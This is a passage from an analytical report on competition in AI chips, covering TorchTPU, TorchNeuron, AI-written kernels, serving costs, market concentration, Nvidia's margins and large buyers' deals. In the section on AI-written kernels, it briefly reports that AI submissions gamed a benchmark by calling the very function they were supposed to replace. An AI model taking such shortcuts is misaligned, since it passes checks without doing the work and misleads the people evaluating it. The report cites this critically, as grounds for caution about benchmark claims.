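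Developers can still compile the whole model for the highest speed. PyTorch's `torch.compile` command records the operations in a graph, and TorchTPU passes the graph to XLA. Unlike with PyTorch/XLA, developers can get the model working first and compile it later. TorchTPU also allows small differences between the programs on different chips.

At its release, TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, including everything that the major deep-learning architectures need for training and inference. PyTorch has over 900 such functions by another count, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Google's figure excludes operations that PyTorch builds from simpler ones.

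Google's test on the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models is better evidence of coverage. The result is a big improvement on the 44% failure rate of 2023, although the earlier test used separate functions rather than whole models. But popular models are the ones Google had most reason to fix, and many of them share a few designs. The test also showed only that the models run, and it didn't include AI companies' private code, where unusual operations are most likely to appear.

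The TorchTPU team warns that changing the device name alone doesn't give peak speed. For example, many models split attention into "heads" that each handle vectors of 64 numbers, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at sizes of 128 or 256. A head of 64 fills only half the width of a 128-wide unit. Basile and colleagues suggest changing the model to use larger heads. That takes little effort before training, but a company with a finished model would have to retrain it or accept the lower speed.

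TorchTPU can be fast when engineers do this work. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, its seventh TPU generation. When training Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, the chips did useful arithmetic at up to 52% of their peak rate. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B on Nvidia's H100s in 2024, though that model was about 50 times larger and harder to spread over a cluster. The 52% is a best case on a common model design, but it shows that PyTorch itself no longer slows the TPU down much.

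### TorchNeuron and ROCm

Amazon released TorchNeuron as a public beta on 20 October 2026, the same day as TorchTPU. It uses the same PyTorch extension point and requires an equally small code change. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows a training loop in which `.to('neuron')` is the only new code. TorchNeuron supports Trainium2 and Trainium3 but not first-generation Trainium.

The beta still has noticeable gaps. According to AWS, if a compiled model uses an operation that Trainium doesn't support, compilation fails by default instead of leaving that operation to the ordinary processor. The mode that merges eager operations is also off by default. Calculations written for 64-bit numbers use 32-bit ones instead, which hardly matters for most AI models but could make a scientific program's results too imprecise.

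Varying input sizes are probably a bigger nuisance. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that a compiled model must be recompiled for each new input size. Hugging Face and AWS therefore advise developers to pad their inputs to a few fixed sizes. If a service pads inputs to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), a 1,100-token prompt goes into the larger size and 46% of the positions are empty. With more sizes, the service would waste less computation but compile more programs. Google was still working on the same problem for TPUs in 2026.

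AMD has less to do here, because its GPUs work much like Nvidia's and PyTorch programs can keep the device name "cuda". Its difficulty is the quality of its software. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AMD as still learning to test its software properly. It also reports that vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, concentrate on Nvidia when a new model comes out, with passable support for AMD on the first day and none yet for TPUs. That delay matters to a company that wants to offer each new open model immediately, even if the TPU version arrives soon afterwards.

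Each rival's investments also help the others. Wheatley reports that Amazon has contributed code to PyTorch itself so that several features don't depend on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD, Google and any start-up with a PyTorch backend can benefit from that work without paying Amazon.

### Portable kernel languages

A backend doesn't help with kernels handwritten for Nvidia chips. A Triton kernel can run on several makers' chips, but the programmer still has to tune it for a particular chip, especially by choosing how large a block of the matrix to process at a time. A block too big for the chip's fast memory spills into slower memory, while one that is too small leaves cores idle.

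Helion, from the PyTorch project, automates more of these choices. The programmer writes something close to ordinary PyTorch, and Helion tries many block sizes and arrangements on the chip and keeps the fastest. It usually produces Triton code, but for TPUs it produces code in Pallas, Google's kernel language, which gives programmers close control over the TPU's memory.

These languages don't yet cover every chip equally well. TorchTPU compiles models through XLA instead of Triton, so a company with Triton kernels has to rewrite them in Pallas or Helion to use them on TPUs. Trainium has its own language, NKI, which registers kernels in a similar way to Triton. Anyone who uses an NKI kernel for training must also supply a second version for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model.

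A kernel can lose its speed advantage even when it moves from one Nvidia GPU to another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tested AI-written Triton kernels that gave correct answers. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of them were slower than PyTorch's own version, compared with 76% on Nvidia's L20.

### What full speed has cost

The best public measurement of a complete move comes from Ibarra and colleagues. They compared how well Google's Ironwood and two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, served Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model, through TorchTPU and vLLM. All three chips used 8-bit numbers.

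| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, when each user gets 100 tokens per second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip, when each user gets 20 per second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in the slower test | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

Ironwood was slower than Nvidia's chips at most settings, but SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs much less per hour to own and run. In the slower test it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, although users had to wait longer for an answer to start.

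These results took hundreds of hours of engineering on a single model, and Google's own engineers did much of the work. Part of it was deciding how to divide the model among devices. Qwen3.5's attention has 32 "query" heads but only two "key-value" heads, too few to split among eight devices. At high load, the engineers therefore gave each device its own group of users and a copy of both key-value heads. Other improvements were tiny but added up. Combining two messages between chips into one saved 80 microseconds per layer in tests on another model, DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds over 58 layers each time the model runs.

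Suppose the tuning took 500 hours at $200 an hour, or $100,000. The B200 costs $0.222 per million tokens in the faster test and Ironwood costs 18% less, so the tuning pays for itself once the company has served enough tokens with this model to have cost about $540,000 on the B200. That is far less than the $30 million porting cost in the earlier example. A company without Google's help might need several times as long, but Ibarra and colleagues expect most of the new kernels to be reusable, and the next company to serve the same model can start from the published code.

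The comparison leaves out two of Nvidia's advantages. Blackwell can use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't, and Nvidia keeps its lead when using them, with some loss of quality. Large Nvidia systems can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Google does this internally, but its software for outside customers wasn't ready. With that method, Nvidia's GB300 system had about a 30% advantage in performance per dollar at medium response times, though Ironwood was competitive at very short and very long ones. A buyer should compare each chip's best available setup, and on that basis the choice in September 2026 depended on the service being run.

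Tuning models for Trainium has also taken time. AWS and the speech-recognition company Deepgram reported gains on particular workloads after months of work on Trainium2, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). TorchNeuron should make it quicker to find out whether a model runs on Trainium, but it does less to shorten the months of tuning that follow.

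### Kernels written by AI

If engineers' time is the main expense, AI systems that write kernels could make moving to another chip much cheaper. The usual starting point for measuring this ability is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks from 2025. The best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of them. Since then, researchers have let models compile a kernel, test it, read the error messages and try again.

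*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations. On an Nvidia A100, Claude Opus 4.6 got 39% right in a single attempt, and 92% when it worked as an agent in Claude Code with up to 30 minutes per operation.

They then repeated the test on five other platforms, three from the Chinese GPU makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX and two from unnamed companies. The table also includes AutoKernel, an agent that specialises in kernels, running on the Chinese model GLM-5.0.

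| Platform | Correct, Claude Code | Speed relative to the platform's own version | Correct, AutoKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

Claude Code got most of the kernels to work on every platform. Its kernels were usually a little slower than each platform's existing ones, and on Platform A they ran at less than a fifth of the speed. The test compares each AI kernel with the same platform's own version, so this result doesn't mean that Platform A is a slow chip. The AI version is useless where a platform already has a good kernel, but even a mediocre one can help a great deal where there is none and the work would fall back to the ordinary processor.

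Some of the failures came from the platforms' software. The Moore Threads compiler often rejected kernels that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed. AI can work around such faults, but this takes longer. Claude Code used 84 million tokens over 9 hours on Nvidia's chip and 173 million over 18 hours on Platform A. Zang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on 15 billion tokens in the whole study. At that average price, the Platform A kernels cost around $230, which would hardly pay an engineer to write two kernels, though Opus was probably more expensive than average.

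The results were worse for the kernels that matter most for serving models. On 50 operations from vLLM, which the researchers tested only on Nvidia's chip, Claude Code's success rate fell to 68%. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50, including versions of attention and low-precision matrix multiplication. In a comparison with Nvidia's cuBLAS library, Claude Code got 94% of the operations right, but its kernels were only about half as fast as the library's.

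Reports that AI-written kernels beat PyTorch should be treated with some caution. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven models on Nvidia's H200 and found that GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules. When the researchers let PyTorch use the tensor cores' faster arithmetic and checked the answers more strictly, the figure dropped to 0.88, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. Zang and colleagues also found dozens of submissions that took illegitimate shortcuts, such as calling the existing function they were supposed to replace.

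Small test problems can mislead too. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks for AI-written TPU kernels, criticises an earlier benchmark because its matrices were too small to keep the TPU's matrix unit busy. Block sizes and memory layout hardly affect a kernel's speed in such a test, but affect it greatly in a real service. AI companies have released stronger models since most of these experiments, so the success rates are likely out of date.

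### Rewriting a program and serving a model

Two reports from the second half of 2026 give very different impressions of what AI can do with large software projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. If AI could move a company's CUDA code to another chip that easily, switching costs would almost disappear.

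OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports less encouraging results. In October the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Companies have to adapt their serving code when they move inference to a new chip.

The two results are compatible. Bun still runs on the same processors, so the new version mainly had to behave like the old one, which tests can check automatically. A compiler already optimized for those processors provided most of the speed. Serving code must be correct and also use thousands of expensive chips efficiently, and a change that speeds up one kernel can slow down the rest of the system.

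OpenAI's figure is also for agents working unaided, while Sumner supervised his. A 25% success rate could still save an engineer a lot of time if failures are easy to detect. Sumner's project is a single success, and we don't know how many similar attempts failed. Neither case involved a move between chips, but together with the kernel experiments they suggest that AI has reduced the effort needed to get software running at all by much more than the effort needed to get it running at full speed.

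### Whether cheap porting also helps Nvidia

AI can write kernels for Nvidia's chips too. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. On Nvidia's B200, the kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a widely used kernel library.

The gains may be larger where engineers have done less tuning. Sereda and colleagues, who work for Gimlet Labs, a company in this business, used the same AI system on two chips. On Nvidia's B200, replacing three kernels in TensorRT-LLM made the whole model 2.1% faster. On an Intel Arc B580, a graphics card with few hand-tuned AI kernels, their versions of 37 small workloads were on average 5.1 times as fast as PyTorch. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first test measured a complete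 model and the second measured short sequences of operations. Part of the gain on the Intel chip also came from less precise arithmetic.

Suppose a rival's chip runs at 60% of the speed of Nvidia's because its kernels are poor, and AI then makes Nvidia's chip 5% faster and the rival's 50% faster. The rival's chip now runs at 90 ÷ 105, or 86%, of the speed of Nvidia's. Both companies' customers are better off, but Nvidia has lost most of its lead. For a new method that nobody has tuned yet, the gains could be about equal, and Nvidia would keep its lead.

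Nvidia has another advantage because AI models learn to program from existing code, and Sereda and colleagues note that this training data is skewed towards CUDA. This is a new network effect, since the more CUDA people write, the better AI becomes at writing it, and the more attractive Nvidia's chips are to anyone who relies on AI programmers. The skew may partly explain why Claude Code needed more tokens on other platforms, though the faulty compilers also played a role.

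Chip makers can make it easier to move AI work to their chips. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) is a collection of training data for AMD kernels. In the paper's tests, when GPT-5 turned PyTorch code into HIP, 75.5% of its kernels compiled but only 24% gave correct answers. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 34% right after training on this data. AMD could therefore reduce Nvidia's advantage by paying for good examples and publishing them, which is much easier than persuading millions of programmers to switch.

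Making porting easier isn't enough to open the market to rivals if network benefits are strong. In the earlier model, a lone user moves only if the rival's advantage, d, exceeds the network benefit, b, plus the switching cost, s. Suppose AI cuts s from 0.3 to 0.03 for everybody, while d stays at 0.6. If b is 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.43 and a lone user moves. If b is 0.8, the threshold falls from 1.10 to 0.83, which is still above d, so the user stays.

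But AI may also lower the network benefit. If an agent can write a missing kernel overnight for a few dollars, it matters less that nobody else has written it. Agents can't yet do this reliably for the hardest serving kernels, so companies that need those kernels still have the most reason to stay with Nvidia.

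## Whether buyers are concentrating on one chip or spreading across several

By the end of 2026, the largest buyers of AI chips were spreading their orders among several makers, while most others still bought or rented Nvidia's. Even so, Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year. The market can look like a near-monopoly or like a leader with one serious rival, depending mostly on how one counts the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

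### Revenue, units and computing capacity

Nvidia's lead is largest in revenue. Its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 was 16 times the figure Huxiu reported in August for AMD, though the comparison is rough because neither figure covers accelerators alone. Akimitsu's study of concentration in the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses an analysts' estimate that one firm supplies 86% of accelerators, between Koh's 80% and Huxiu's 90%.

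Measuring market share by revenue understates the importance of in-house chips. Google doesn't sell TPUs to itself, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values them at roughly what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Suppose Google pays $10,000 for a chip that does the same work as a $30,000 Nvidia chip. With equal numbers of the two, Nvidia would have 75% of the spending but only half of the computing power.

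Counting units has a different fault, because it treats a small inference chip as equal to the most powerful GPU. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites unit counts from the International Data Corporation that give Nvidia 34% of shipments in China in the first half of 2026.

Computing capacity is closer to what buyers care about. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses specifications on paper and leaves out software and networking, so it probably overstates the usable capacity of chips with weaker software.

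Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments in H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. The table shows each maker's calculated share of three markets. The last row is a concentration index, explained below.

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of GPUs | Share of merchant chips | Share of all accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 92.9% | 89.2% | 65.6% |
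| Google | 976,000 | – | – | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | – | – | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | – | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | | 8,680 | 8,020 | 4,820 |

These are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's share of all accelerators would be 59% if Google had shipped 1.5 times as much as estimated, and 71% if Google had shipped two-thirds as much. The difference between the 65.6% here and the three-fifths that Hindustan Times gave in November 2026 is therefore too small to show that Nvidia's share fell.

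### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

A firm with 80% of a market adds 6,400 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by itself. The other 20% adds almost nothing if it is split among many tiny firms and 400 if it belongs to a single rival, so the index must lie between 6,400 and 6,800. Koh's estimate therefore puts high-end data-centre chips far above the American threshold, however the other sellers divide the rest of the market.

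Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about 1.2 for GPUs and 2.1 for all accelerators, so the market is still very concentrated when in-house chips are included. Akimitsu puts the index for cloud infrastructure much lower, at 1,410.

The right count depends on what a buyer could use instead. A company that wanted to put chips in its own data centre in 2025 couldn't buy a TPU, so the merchant market was the relevant one. A company that rented computing power could use a TPU through Google's cloud, so the wider count makes more sense for it. The wider count has become more relevant since Google began selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026.

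Even a well-chosen index doesn't show why a market is concentrated. It would be the same whether Nvidia's customers preferred its chips or felt trapped by them. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that authorities have to examine each market to find the cause.

### What the largest buyers have done

The best-known moves away from relying on Nvidia alone were at very different stages by December 2026.

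| Buyer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Google's TPUs | Running models for users, as of October 2026 |
| Oracle | Google's TPUs, to rent to cloud customers | Launch planned for 2027 |
| Anthropic | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs | In use, with more on order |
| OpenAI | AMD's GPUs, 6 gigawatts | Agreed in October 2025, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its own chips, developed with Broadcom, 10 gigawatts | Agreed in October 2025 and still described as a joint development in August 2026 |

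Meta uses TPUs even though it designs its own chips and also buys from AMD. Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's AI GPUs to Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October that TPUs were serving Meta's models in production, with the help of new PyTorch software. Inference is easier to divide between chips than training because a company can send some users' requests to TPUs and others to GPUs, whereas a single training run normally uses one kind of chip throughout. Meta could therefore rely on TPUs for much of its inference and still need Nvidia for training.

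Oracle's plan matters more to companies that rent chips. Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, reports that Oracle will be the first rival cloud provider to offer Google's TPUs.

Anthropic has gone furthest in using several kinds of chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, and it also runs its models on Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. By August 2026, according to Huxiu, its contracts for non-Nvidia chips were worth tens of billions of dollars. Because its models already run on all three chip families, Anthropic can place each new order wherever the price or delivery date is best.

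OpenAI's agreement with AMD includes the kind of payment that the theory recommends offering the first buyer to adopt a platform. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises. If other buyers follow OpenAI and AMD prospers, OpenAI shares in the gain. This is a very expensive way to win a customer, which suggests AMD thought a good chip at a normal price would not be enough.

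The agreements are very large, but they don't always turn into installed chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that all the chips in Epoch AI's database needed a little over 10 gigawatts of power, about the size of OpenAI's plan with Broadcom alone. That plan runs to the end of 2029, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which dates from after April 2026, still describes OpenAI as predominantly an Nvidia user.

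Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together owned or rented fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The big cloud companies' chip choices affect much more of the market.

Nvidia's own accounts give a better idea of what those companies are doing. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) splits Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and $47.5 billion from everyone else. The second group includes AI laboratories, ordinary companies and "neoclouds", newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. Over the year, sales to hyperscalers grew by 71% and sales to the others nearly tripled, which implies that the hyperscalers' share of the revenue fell from 69% to 56%.

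This would be expected if the giants were turning to their own chips while smaller buyers stayed with Nvidia. It could also mean that investors were putting large sums into neoclouds. The two groups overlap, because a neocloud's biggest customer may be a giant. Meta has rented outside computing power since late 2025, and CoreWeave had contracts worth $22.4 billion with OpenAI. Nvidia's sales to the giants also still grew by 71%, which is very fast if those customers are leaving. The hyperscalers added other chips to their Nvidia purchases, but there is little sign yet that they replaced Nvidia's chips.

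### How often buyers choose again

Old machines slow change less in the AI chip market than in most markets, because most AI computing capacity is new. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70% of it is less than a year old and only 9% is more than two years old, even if nobody ever throws a chip away.

Nvidia's large installed base therefore gives it less protection than IBM's did. If Nvidia's share of new capacity dropped from 65% to 40% and stayed there, its share of all capacity would fall to about 48% within a year.

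Chip generations also pass quickly. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's B300 was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, had dropped below 10%. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a new product nearly every year, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

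Analysts disagree about how long an AI chip stays useful. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton University commentary, Kshirsagar argues for one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Spreading the cost of a $30,000 chip over three years instead of six raises the annual expense from $5,000 to $10,000. Kshirsagar's evidence includes an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used GPUs physically last one to two years, and three at most. Kshirsagar also expects newer chips to make old ones uneconomic even if they still work. Epoch AI is less pessimistic and thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

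One to three years looks too short an estimate of a chip's useful life during a shortage. Once a company has paid for a chip, the chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and space cost. Huang's claim about rising rents for six-year-old GPUs also points to a longer life. Either way, growth means buyers have to choose which chips to buy again long before their current ones wear out.

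A company that buys chips often can still be tied to its earlier choices, because its CUDA code and its engineers' habits outlast any chip, and its contracts can too. OpenAI mostly rents its computing power under long-term contracts, so the chips it chooses today will stay in its fleet for years.

Nvidia's yearly releases also give customers who switch to a rival less time to recover the cost of moving. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous system, Grace Blackwell. Moving to another maker's chip can take several months of tuning. If that work takes six months, the new chip runs well for only half of the year before Nvidia's next generation arrives.

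### When chips are scarce

Market shares reflect buyers' preferences best when everyone can buy as much as they like, but AI chips have been in very short supply. Nvidia (2025) reported in November that its GPUs for cloud companies had sold out. Huxiu wrote in August 2026 that hyperscalers were almost certain to look for alternatives because they were building data centres faster than the supply of chips was growing.

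Supply is particularly tight at two steps in making an accelerator. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working chip, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of it at 90%. Google, Amazon and AMD need both, as Nvidia does.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects market shares. Buyers want 100 chips, but the industry can package only 80. Nvidia has reserved packaging for 64 chips and its rivals for 16.

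| | Most buyers want Nvidia | Many buyers want a rival |
|---|---|---|
| First choice Nvidia | 90 | 60 |
| First choice a rival | 10 | 40 |
| Nvidia chips sold | 64 | 64 |
| Rival chips sold | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia's share | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, six buyers who wanted Nvidia's chips settle for a rival's. In the second, four buyers who wanted a rival's chips settle for Nvidia's. In each case, another 20 buyers get no chips. Nvidia's share is 80% in both cases, even though its popularity differs greatly.

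The same problem affects the large buyers' deals. Meta may have taken TPUs because they were cheaper for its work or because it couldn't get enough GPUs. If it was short of GPUs, it might return to Nvidia when supply improves, though it would have less reason to after paying to make its software work on TPUs.

Nvidia has $390 billion in supply commitments, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Nvidia's products cost it about $29 billion in the quarter to October, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. It will need the supply much sooner if it grows as it expects. Kerravala adds that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

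But supply also depends on demand. Nvidia can promise suppliers $390 billion because it is confident of selling the chips, and suppliers are more willing to expand for a customer with such sales. A company that expects few buyers will not reserve much packaging. So what looks like an accident of supply may partly result from the expectations described in Katz and Shapiro's model, operating one step further up the supply chain.

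Waiting lists would help separate the two explanations. If buyers were queuing for Nvidia's chips while rivals had unsold stock, Nvidia's share would understate its popularity. If rivals had also sold everything they could make, their small shares would be weak evidence of what buyers thought of them. A few quarters of ample supply would be the best test, because buyers could then get the chips they most wanted.

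### Margins and prices

The table shows Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products. A falling margin would suggest rivals are eroding Nvidia's lead, while a steady one would fit lock-in. The figures come from Nvidia's annual results, quarterly releases and the forecast in the November filing.

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | 75.5% |
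| Year to January 2026 | 71.3% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.5% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.5% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.9% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |

Rivals had little to do with the four-point dip in Nvidia's margin in the year to January 2026. About two of those points came from a $4.5 billion write-off on chips designed for China, after the American government restricted their export. The margin then returned to 75%, even as TPUs were becoming a more serious alternative.

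That recovery is evidence against the claim that competition was already reducing the margin. It doesn't prove lock-in, because the shortage could also have kept the margin high.

Rising costs alone could also explain the forecast fall in Nvidia's margin to 71–72%, without any added pressure from competitors. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. For example, a chip that sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make has a margin of 75%. If the cost rises by 14% to $8,550 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5%.

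Suppose Nvidia then raises the price by the same $1,050. It still makes $22,500 on each chip, but its margin is only 72.5%. To get back to 75%, it would have to charge $34,200, an increase four times as large as the rise in its costs. Nvidia's pricing in 2027 will therefore be more informative than its margin. If it can raise prices by much more than its costs while rivals have comparable chips in stock, lock-in is the more likely explanation. If rivals are sold out too, the increase will again be weak evidence of lock-in.

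Prices per chip have been fairly steady. Kshirsagar uses about $30,000 for an H100 in 2025, the same as Huxiu's figure for a top accelerator in August 2026. But the price of a given amount of work has fallen steeply. Kshirsagar cites a four- to fivefold gain in inference speed from the H100 to the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs with a CPU. Even if a GB200 costs twice as much as an H100, the same work costs at most half as much as it does on an H100.

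A monopolist would also have reason to deliver such a fall, so it doesn't show that competition is healthy. Nvidia's customers already own millions of working GPUs, and replacing them is only worthwhile if new ones do much more for the money. Comparing Nvidia's chips with rival chips at the same date is more informative. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, Google's Ironwood served a model for 18% less than Nvidia's B200 at one speed, yet Nvidia sold everything it could make.

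### Whether smaller buyers benefit

Small companies can benefit from large tech companies' experiments by renting the chips those companies design in-house and using the software they publish. For example, Google announced an open-source program for serving models on TPUs in October 2026.

If large tech companies switch some of their purchases away from Nvidia, they might also leave more of its chips for everyone else. The effect is smaller when TPUs and GPUs compete for the same packaging and memory. If Meta takes 10,000 TPUs in place of 10,000 similar GPUs, other buyers can get those GPUs, but the TPUs have used manufacturing capacity that could have made more GPUs, so the total number of chips barely changes.

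Lower prices would be the largest benefit, but the evidence for them is weak. Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer pays, but its average margin limits how large its discounts can be. Suppose hyperscalers, which account for 56% of the revenue, paid $25,000 for a chip that cost $7,500 to make, a margin of 70%. For the average margin to be 75%, everyone else would have to pay about $40,000. So either the hyperscalers' threats to leave have won them only modest discounts or smaller customers are paying a lot more, and both possibilities are bad for small buyers.

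Small buyers are also becoming more dependent on large ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Neoclouds are the main alternative to renting from these five, but they depend on Nvidia for financial support as well as chips. Tunguz reports that Nvidia had $102 billion of commitments to lease cloud and data-centre capacity, including $32 billion of agreements directly with neoclouds. Nvidia has also invested in some of them. In November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company would be "disciplined & selective" in its support.

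Tunguz thinks this is a mistake, because a broad customer base is Nvidia's best defence against hyperscalers that build their own chips. Neoclouds don't design competing chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want them to survive. If the hyperscalers' move to their own chips leads Nvidia to help neoclouds, small companies that rent from neoclouds may benefit.

### One open ecosystem or several closed ones

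Nvidia keeps most of its software closed but sells its chips widely, and all the large clouds rent them out. Google and Amazon are more open with their software, but for years outsiders could use each company's chips only by renting them from that company. A market split among several chips, each available only from its designer, might be no better for customers than one dominated by a single chip that is widely available.

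Three closed ecosystems of equal size would have an HHI of about 3,300, compared with 10,000 for a single supplier. This comparison assumes that customers can choose among all three. If each customer's programs run well on only one, that customer still faces a single seller, and the market is less competitive than the HHI would indicate.

Closed ecosystems have one advantage on price. Akimitsu cites a classic result in economics, that two monopolists in a supply chain charge more than a single company doing both jobs, because each adds its own markup. In an invented example, Nvidia sells a chip to a cloud company for $30,000, and the cloud company charges renters $36,000 over the chip's life. If Google gets an equivalent chip from its suppliers for $12,000, it could charge renters $30,000 and still keep $18,000. But it will only charge that little if it wants to win customers from clouds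 that use Nvidia's chips, since otherwise it can set its price just below theirs.

Google also competes with some of the companies that rent its chips. Anthropic needs TPUs to run models that compete with Google's Gemini, and in a shortage Google has to decide how many TPUs to keep for itself. Nvidia has less reason to favour one AI developer over another, though its investments in customers could give it a reason to favour them.

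Splitting the market also divides the network benefit. In the earlier model with b = 0.8, a user of one universal chip gets the full 0.8, but a user of one of four equal ecosystems gets only 0.2. If half of the benefit comes from software that works on every chip, the user of the smaller ecosystem gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The loss from splitting the market then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so a much smaller price cut would make up for it. Several ecosystems are therefore likely to serve buyers better than one if software moves easily between them. If it doesn't, the largest companies would benefit from the competition, but small companies would have to deal with incompatible tools.

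The distinction between open and closed chip ecosystems was already becoming less clear by late 2026. Google was selling TPUs to outsiders, and Oracle's plan would let customers rent them from a second cloud. A TPU user who disliked Google's cloud prices, or who competed with Google, could then move to Oracle without changing chips. Both clouds would still depend on Google to supply the chips.

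## Whether to sell AI chips to rivals or withhold them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has changed how strict the restrictions are several times. Some of the disagreement over them is about network effects. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips make CUDA more valuable to its other users, but they also gain computing power that can help China's AI companies and armed forces.

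### What makes a good strategic

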